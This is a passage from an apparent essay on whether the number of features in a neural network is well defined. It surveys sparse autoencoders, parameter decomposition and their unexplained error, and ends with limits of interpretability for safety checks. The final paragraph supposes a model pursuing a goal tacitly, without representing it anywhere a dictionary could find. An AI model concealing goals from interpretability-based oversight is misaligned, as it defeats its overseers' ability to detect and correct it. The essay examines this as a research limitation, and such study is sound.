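The total is 2 every time because the plane has two dimensions. With N such directions, the squared overlaps in each denominator add up to N/2, so each capacity is 2/N and the N capacities add up to 2. For other arrangements, the total can be lower than the number of dimensions the directions span, but never higher. For example, two directions 45 degrees apart each have a capacity of 2/3, for a total of 4/3.

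Capacity describes how dimensions are divided among features, and the total doesn't determine how many features share them. The total also differs from the maximum number of nearly orthogonal directions, which grows exponentially with dimension. Double counting an isolated direction doesn't change the total, because each copy has a capacity of 1/2. But the total can't be used to count features, since it can be the same for two features as for a hundred. Calculating each feature's share also requires the full list of directions, which researchers lack for a language model.

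### Features that the rest of the network treats alike

The measures so far ignore what later layers do with the activations. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates. Then adding (1, 0) to those coordinates has the same effect on the rest of the network as adding (0, 1). An SAE could still give each direction its own latent, because the two are perpendicular. But if a feature is something that the network uses, it is reasonable to count them as one.

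Bricken and colleagues' features for full stops might merge under this rule, because they all have similar effects on the next token. That depends on which effects are compared, since two features could affect the next token in the same way but affect much later tokens differently. Comparing only the final output would merge such features in some contexts, while comparing every later layer would keep them separate.

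Real effects are rarely identical, so the rule also needs a tolerance, which brings back the problem of counting clusters on a line. If the network responds almost identically to neighbouring shades in a series of 20 from red to yellow, merging similar neighbours can turn all 20 into one feature, even though the network clearly distinguishes red from yellow.

Hänni and colleagues describe a simpler method, which finds directions with singular value decomposition and ranks them by their effect on the output. The score of direction j is its singular value σⱼ, which measures how much the activations vary along it, multiplied by the average rate at which the output changes as the activations move in that direction. The researcher still chooses how many of the highest-scoring directions to keep. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the average, so a direction could score zero even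 though it matters on every input.

An end-to-end SAE is trained to keep the model's predictions the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, which can greatly change the number of latents. Shi and colleagues report a case in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction, along which the activations varied greatly, while an end-to-end SAE also trained to preserve later activations had two. Replacing the activations' components along that direction with values from other inputs, everywhere after the first token, barely changed the output, so most of the 593 latents described variation that the model hardly used. However, SAEs trained only to preserve the output learned different latents from different random seeds, so judging latents by their effects can remove spurious ones without making the remaining list unique.

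Hänni and colleagues also propose an experiment to estimate the number of features from performance alone. It would train pairs of networks at many widths of a given layer, with one network in each pair keeping only its few largest activations in that layer. If this restriction forces every feature onto its own neuron, the restricted network should match the other only when the layer has at least as many neurons as features. The smallest width at which the two perform equally well would then estimate the number of features. However, wider networks may learn more features, so the number being estimated could change with the width.

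### Counting components of the weights

Parameter decomposition counts parts of the network's weights instead of parts of its activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced in 2025, splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. Training favours simple components and as few of them as possible on any one input. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses smaller pieces and tests them by randomly weakening the ones that an input supposedly doesn't need, so it needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. Shi and colleagues report that the attribution-based method recovers the known mechanisms of toy models, including models with features in superposition and mechanisms spread across layers. It is still unclear how to group the stochastic method's pieces into whole mechanisms. In its toy models, the correct groups were known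 in advance.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. Each subcomponent takes the amount of the incoming vector that lies along one direction and outputs that amount along another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

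A second small network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance, g, for each token. A subcomponent with a g of 1 has to stay fully on, while one with a g of 0 can be set anywhere between fully on and fully off and the output should stay the same, however the other unimportant subcomponents are set. Training tries random settings and searches for those that damage the output most.

This requirement discourages the kind of splitting that affects SAEs. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional input. Two perpendicular subcomponents can do this exactly. Suppose we instead use eight narrow ones, evenly spaced around the half-circle, and count only the one nearest to the input as important. The output is about right when the other seven are off, but the requirement also covers the case where they are all on, and then the output is four times too large. This requirement doesn't apply to SAEs,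 because their inactive latents are always off.

Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from about 19,000 to 156,000, which is half to four times the number in their main decomposition. The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. For transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer computes, the number of active latents grew almost in proportion to the width. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in every model they had decomposed. No other method discussed here has produced such a clear plateau on a trained language model, so this is the best evidence that some count of a network's parts could be stable.

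The level of the plateau still depends on conventions. The main decomposition has 9,972 live subcomponents under a different rule, which counts a subcomponent as live if its average causal importance exceeds one in a million. The researchers also chose the weights of the five terms in the training loss, and one of these terms directly rewards splitting. It penalizes a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens in a batch by an amount proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 666 for one subcomponent used on 100 tokens, but about 567 in total for two used on 50 tokens each.

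Bushnaq and colleagues added this term because some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs. They illustrate the problem with 64 small circuits packed into layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and the circuits in each group sum to a rank-one matrix. Without the added term, the penalty on importance does not favor 64 subcomponents over eight. The count could therefore stay the same across capacities and still be wrong.

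The decomposition also falls short of its own standard, because supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still change the output drastically. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the decomposed and original models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging settings of these subcomponents, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness may not be desirable. But with only the important subcomponents on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. A more faithful decomposition might need a different number of parts.

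According to Shi and colleagues, parameter decomposition could be applied to models of up to about 100 million parameters as of 2026. Researchers have trained SAEs on models with 27 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. It is unclear whether the plateau would also appear in a larger model that has learned many more rare facts.

Even a perfect decomposition would not give a count of features. The nearly 10,000 live subcomponents are spread over 24 matrices, and several may respond to the same property. In one matrix, for example, one subcomponent fires on "it", and another fires on words such as "it" and "there" that often precede "is". Other subcomponents don't seem to represent a property of the text at all. Two in the same attention layer are important on more than 96% of tokens, and together they direct attention to the tokens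 just before the current one.

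## Does an unstable count show that there is no true number?

Counts of features change with nearly every setting that a researcher can choose, so one might conclude that there is nothing definite to count. The sceptical argument goes as follows:

- A well-defined quantity does not depend on arbitrary choices.
- Every known count of features depends on the sparsity penalty, the width of the dictionary, the kind of unit and the data.
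- Those choices are arbitrary.
- Therefore, the number of features in a network is not well defined.

The claim about known counts is close to true. In the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, the number of active subcomponents hardly changed when the number available grew eightfold, but subcomponents are parts of the weights, not features. The rest of the argument is easier to dispute.

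### Poor instruments and missing quantities

A quantity may be independent of arbitrary choices even if every measurement of it depends on them. With synthetic data, for example, the researcher knows the true number of features, and SAEs can still get it wrong. They can explain most of the variance while recovering almost none of the known features. The training loss can also favour far too many latents. In the case that Shi and colleagues review, the data were two round clouds of points, but 1,000 latents had a lower loss than two for every penalty weight up to about 7.

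These failures weaken the sceptical argument, but they don't show that a language model has a true number of features, because in these tests a person chose the number.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a fault of this kind in SAEs trained on real language models. Some models produce enormous values in a few neurons on a few tokens, which puts 70% to 99.9% of a middle layer's variance along one direction. That direction is well defined, and a standard method finds it easily. But SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active reconstructed it from different latents in each run.

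Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation vector is (4, 0). One latent pointing along (1, 0) can rebuild the vector with an activation of 4. Two latents pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also rebuild it, with activations of 2.5 each, because their vertical parts cancel. Infinitely many other pairs would work too. If an SAE limits only the number of active latents, and the limit allows two, its training objective doesn't favour either solution. A penalty on total activation favours the single latent, because its total is 4 and the pair's is 5.

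Delisle and Tan added this penalty to SAEs on GPT-2 and looked at the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. The share of them that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. So most of this instability came from the SAEs. But the penalty did not improve the count. The number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, although the runs now agreed on most of them. Removing the dominant direction from the data also made the most important latents recur, but the share of all latents in a dictionary that recurred still ranged from 44% to 68%.

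If a true number exists, better methods should give counts that agree, and that are correct when tested on realistic data with a known answer. If a method passed such tests but its count on language models still varied with dictionary width, that would be good evidence that no true number exists. Current SAEs fail too many of the tests for us to conclude much from their disagreement.

To see how SAEs behave when there are no sparse features to find, Gao and colleagues trained them on random Gaussian data. According to Shi and colleagues, the removable part of the error fell roughly as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with n^(−0.26) for activations from GPT-2 Small. At these rates, halving the removable error takes about 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 and more than 30 million times as many on the random data. SAEs therefore detect some structure in the network, but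 that structure need not be a finite list of features.

In a discussion of his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith proposes a sharper test. If a network has a set of true features, a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should converge to it, perhaps with an abrupt change in the curves as the settings vary. He knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. That seems too pessimistic, because SAEs on some synthetic data do improve sharply near the true number of features. Nobody has reported such a change for a language model, but as with the smooth error curve for GPT-4, this may only mean that the set is very large.

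### Whether the network could settle the choices

The sparsity penalty is arbitrary in the sense that the researcher adds it and the network never uses it. But the network's own computation might still determine the right units. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes that true features should be a property of the weights and recognisable without the full dataset. Toy models meet this standard, but the post leaves open whether SAE latents do.

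The coloured shapes show how weights could settle the count. Suppose the next layer has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, and each neuron responds only to its own property. Changing blue to red then affects only the colour neurons, so the next layer responds to six features. If it instead had a separate neuron for each coloured shape, there would be a case for counting nine. The activation vectors could be identical in the two networks, so an SAE trained on those vectors could not distinguish the networks.

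The weights could also determine how much error to allow. If a neuron doesn't respond to inputs below 0.5, interference smaller than that doesn't affect it. However, different neurons have different thresholds, and a layer may use colours, shapes and their combinations. Parameter decomposition is the most developed attempt to base these choices on the weights, but researchers still choose how strongly to reward simplicity and splitting. So the choices may not be arbitrary in principle, but nobody has yet derived all of them from a network.

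### Numbers that need a scale or a unit

The premise that a well-defined quantity can't depend on arbitrary choices is too strong. Benoît Mandelbrot's 1967 paper *How Long Is the Coast of Britain?* gives the standard counterexample. A shorter ruler follows more of the bays and headlands, so it gives a longer coast. Using measurements by Lewis Fry Richardson, Mandelbrot described the length as roughly

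M × G^(1 − D),

where G is the length of the ruler, and M and D are constants for a given coast. For the west coast of Britain, D is about 1.25, so halving the ruler adds about 19% to the length. For the much smoother coast of South Africa, D is about 1.02, and halving the ruler adds only about 1.4%. Neither coast has a length independent of the ruler. But the length at a 100-kilometre ruler is objective, and so is D, which doesn't depend on the ruler over the range where the formula holds.

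For a dictionary, the equivalent of D would be how quickly the number of latents must grow as we allow less error. A formula that Shi and colleagues quote for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B implies that halving the removable error takes about nine times as many latents. For GPT-4 with 32 latents active, Gao and colleagues' formula gives about 70 times as many. The rate could differ between networks as D differs between coasts, but it also depends on how many latents may be active. Allowing 512 in the GPT-4 formula lowers the factor from 70 to about 12. The rate of growth is therefore not a property of the network alone, though it may be one once we fix the sparsity, the type of SAE and the data.

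Gottlob Frege argued in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that a number belongs to a concept, such as "card in this pile", and not to the pile by itself. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks for its number, you can't answer until you know what to count. The same pile may be one pack, four suits or 52 cards, and all three answers are objective because each belongs to a different concept.

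Frege also saw that some concepts do not support a count. Part of a red surface is also red, so "red thing" doesn't determine where one thing ends and the next begins. To support a count, a concept has to separate the things that fall under it and can't allow us to divide them at will. "Feature" often fails to do this. If "dog" is a feature and each breed is one too, or if every arc of a continuous circle can have its own latent, dividing a feature gives more features. Requiring features to be indivisible would help, provided there is a definite test for indivisibility and the division eventually stops.

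The sceptic is therefore right that "the number of features" does not name a quantity unless the settings are specified. But this doesn't show that the count at fixed settings is subjective. The sceptic could still call such a count uninteresting, since different settings give different answers and none is special, but that objection would be much weaker if the count stayed about the same over a wide range of settings.

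### Rival views of what the units are

The most natural basis for a single number is Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a network has a set of true features. The reasoning, as stated in *A is for Absorption*, is that SAEs should be able to recover the model's true features if few are active at once and each has its own direction. The theorems on unique dictionaries support a version of this claim, and the latents that persist across widths are consistent with it. But both conditions are assumptions about the network, and anyone who believes in true features also has to explain why SAEs go wrong even when the features are known.

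Feature absorption is part of that explanation. Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma-2-2B where a latent for words beginning with S fails to fire on the word "short", and a latent specific to that word fires instead. Switching off this second latent lowers the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changes the score by no more than 0.5. The effect disappears if one first removes the part of the second latent's direction that encodes "begins with S". So the model does use the first letter here, but the SAE has put that information in the latent for "short" instead of the latent for words beginning with S. This supports the realist on one feature, though a single case can't show that all features form a definite list.

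Leask and colleagues are more pragmatic. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Since no SAE width seems to produce such a set, they advise researchers to try several widths and choose whichever suits the task. This advice is sensible for someone who wants to steer a model or detect a topic, because they can measure which width works best. It helps much less if someone wants to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, because they have no measure of success for deciding when to stop adding latents.

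Smith criticizes the more basic view that a network computes entirely with directions, each standing for one concept that people can understand. On that view, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but objects to concluding that they represent everything this way.

One of his arguments comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, and tacitly if it simply behaves according to the rule. A chess program may have no feature for how knights move, only circuits that together produce legal knight moves. Similarly, AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a search through many possible continuations. Its choice then has a definite cause, but perhaps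 no part of the system represents the reason for it.

Smith also points out that a network may track something like how many times it has repeated a step. Such a counter would have a clear role in the computation but correspond to nothing in the text, so people would struggle to interpret it by looking only at the texts on which it fires.

The replies to the essay mostly concern how to test it. One reader observed that existing techniques can't distinguish computation that doesn't use feature directions from computation that uses directions people can't understand. Smith answered that a mechanism that has a clear function but doesn't fit the feature model would be evidence for computation without feature directions. Another reader suggested that the ordinary neuron layers of a language model are such mechanisms. Smith agreed that this is the most straightforward reading, but noted that defenders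 of features hope to explain those layers as operations on directions too. He also warned that people can always protect the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer.

In a later review of his essay, Smith writes that he should have said outright that the strong hypothesis is wrong. His main reason is that explaining a model's understanding of dogs by the activation of a "dog" feature leads to a regress, because one still has to explain how the feature comes to mean "dog". He finds it more defensible to say that directions are a network's main internal format, whether or not each has a simple meaning, but he is sceptical of that too. He says the strong hypothesis was once widespread among interpretability researchers but is now much less common.

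These arguments give more reason to doubt that a count is useful than to doubt that it exists. A counter with no meaning in the text could still be one feature, and a network could have exactly ten million features while also having tacit knowledge that none of them represents. Smith's doubt that the world divides naturally into simple concepts is more relevant to counting, because it suggests that people may never agree on Frege's unit. But this doubt applies mainly to human concepts. We might still be able to count units identified by their role in the network, and Smith recommends starting from function.

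Bhalla and colleagues propose geometric objects as the basic units. In their mathematical model, an activation vector is a sum of points drawn from a few of m manifolds, where a manifold may be a curve, a surface or a single direction. They suggest this would explain why SAEs are unstable, since different tilings of one curve can be equally valid.

This would change the question from how many directions there are to what m is. In their test on synthetic data, grouping latents by when each one fired recovered the manifolds they had built in. But they do not claim that real networks satisfy the model, and they say it is an open problem whether "manifold" is the right name for the shapes they find. Deciding whether two curves are parts of one surface raises Frege's question again.

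### What safety loses without a number

If we knew that a model had exactly ten million features, a list of ten million different ones would be complete. Without the total, enumerative safety loses this check. Another way to check a dictionary is to look for anything it leaves out, by examining the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

A full list has an entry for every feature, whereas full coverage only requires that nothing is left over. For the coloured shapes, six latents and nine latents both give full coverage, so one can establish coverage without deciding which count is right. But coverage alone is easy to achieve. The 512 neurons of a layer describe its activations without error, but people often can't understand them individually. To be useful for safety, the units must cover the activations and be clear enough for someone to check each one for danger.

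Coverage is at least easier to reproduce than a list of latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, over eight runs, the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 11.28% to 11.31% on one layer and from 15.43% to 15.59% on another. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with 16 latents active, increasing the total from 512 to 2,048 changed the explained share by less than one percentage point. These SAEs described satellite data, not text. On one of the two models, only 2.7% of the variance was unexplained, so a change of nearly one point would be a sizable part of that.

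### What SAEs leave unexplained

Interpretability researchers often call this remainder the dark matter of SAEs. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied it in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the error vector x − x̂ from the original vector x. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, averaged over dimensions.

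Missing features would make the error predictable in this way. Suppose an SAE has no latent for "French" and the feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. The error then contains that direction whenever the text is French, and a linear map can predict this by measuring how far x extends along it. The predictable part of the error also shrank as the SAEs got wider, as expected if wider SAEs find more of the missing features.

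In a middle layer of each Gemma model, the unpredictable part of the error stayed a roughly constant share of the variance as the dictionaries grew, as long as L0 stayed the same. If this continues at larger widths, adding latents will never remove it. Engels and colleagues suspected that this part contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part, so they trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. This supports their suspicion, but the differences are small.

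The unpredictable part also affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. A better method of choosing the active latents cut the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed this part. Allowing more latents to be active reduced it, so at least some of it depends on the sparsity setting. In other layers, it also fell somewhat as the SAEs widened.

The formula for Gemma 2 9B gives a total unexplained share of about 31% with 16,384 latents and 22% with a million, and the share approaches 18.6% with unlimited width. Shi and colleagues caution that 18.6% is an extrapolation and not a proven minimum for every method.

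Later work shows that even a tiny share of unexplained variance can be misleading. If one direction has 99.9% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs only that direction explains 99.9% of the variance but misses everything else. Delisle and Tan found something close to this in Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training cut this error by about a third. The table lists their figures with others that Shi and colleagues collected.

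| Model | What the figure measures | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | activation variance | 0.04% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | activation variance outside the dominant direction | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | activation variance, extrapolated to unlimited width | 18.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | activation variance | at most 35% |
| An 18-layer language model | influence that passes through error terms | 39% |
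| Claude 3.5 Haiku | prompts without a satisfying explanation | about 75% |

These percentages have different denominators, so we can't rank the models by them. The last one also depends on the researchers' own judgement of which explanations were satisfying.

Another measure of coverage is how well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. A common score is 0% if the replacement does no better than setting the activations to zero and 100% if it does as well as the original. On GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues' SAE with 768 latents scored 91.5%, and their SAE with 98,304 scored 98.0%. By this score the 768-latent SAE seems nearly complete, but the next larger SAE had hundreds of latents with no close match in the smaller one.

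Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argues that such scores are misleading. Setting a layer to zero does so much damage that almost any reasonable replacement looks good by comparison. An SAE might capture only 10% or 50% of the features and still raise the prediction loss only slightly. The same increase in loss also matters more for a good model than for a poor one. Different measures of coverage can also favour different SAEs. For example, *ReSAE* (2026) describes a type of SAE that explains less variance than an ordinary one but preserves the model's predictions better when SAEs replace several layers at once.

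### Judging coverage without a total

An SAE that left no error on any input would cover the activations completely, whether or not the number of features was well defined. Real SAEs always leave some error, and without a total number of features to compare against, nobody can say how many features that error might contain. Suppose a feature occurs once in a million tokens and contributes 1% of a typical vector's variance when it is present. Omitting it adds one hundred-millionth to the unexplained share of the variance. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance could therefore be missing a million such features.

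Checking the error on each input separately would be safer than relying on an average. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones, so researchers can identify passages that the dictionary describes badly and treat conclusions about them with caution. But a feature that is small even when present can still matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split the vector for a concept into a part closely tied to the model's possible outputs and a remainder. The first part had only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same part of another concept's vector brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when researchers swapped the remainder. The result comes from one report on private models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

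Coverage is easier to judge for properties that researchers can name in advance. Researchers have tested SAEs on models trained on records of chess games, where the rules determine what there is to know about the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 for having latents that detect particular board properties, while simple linear classifiers trained on the same activations scored 0.98. The activations clearly contained the information, and the SAEs had missed much of it. The researchers could tell this without knowing the total number of features. A safety team could check for a specific danger in the same way if it had reliable examples to test against, but the check would not reveal dangers that nobody had thought to name.

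Smith similarly distinguishes finding examples of worrying behaviour from guaranteeing that there are none. An incomplete dictionary can still help find examples. A guarantee requires more than full coverage of the activations, because a model could pursue a goal tacitly, through many small dispositions, without representing the goal anywhere. Someone could then understand every entry in a dictionary that reconstructs the activations without error and still not find the goal.
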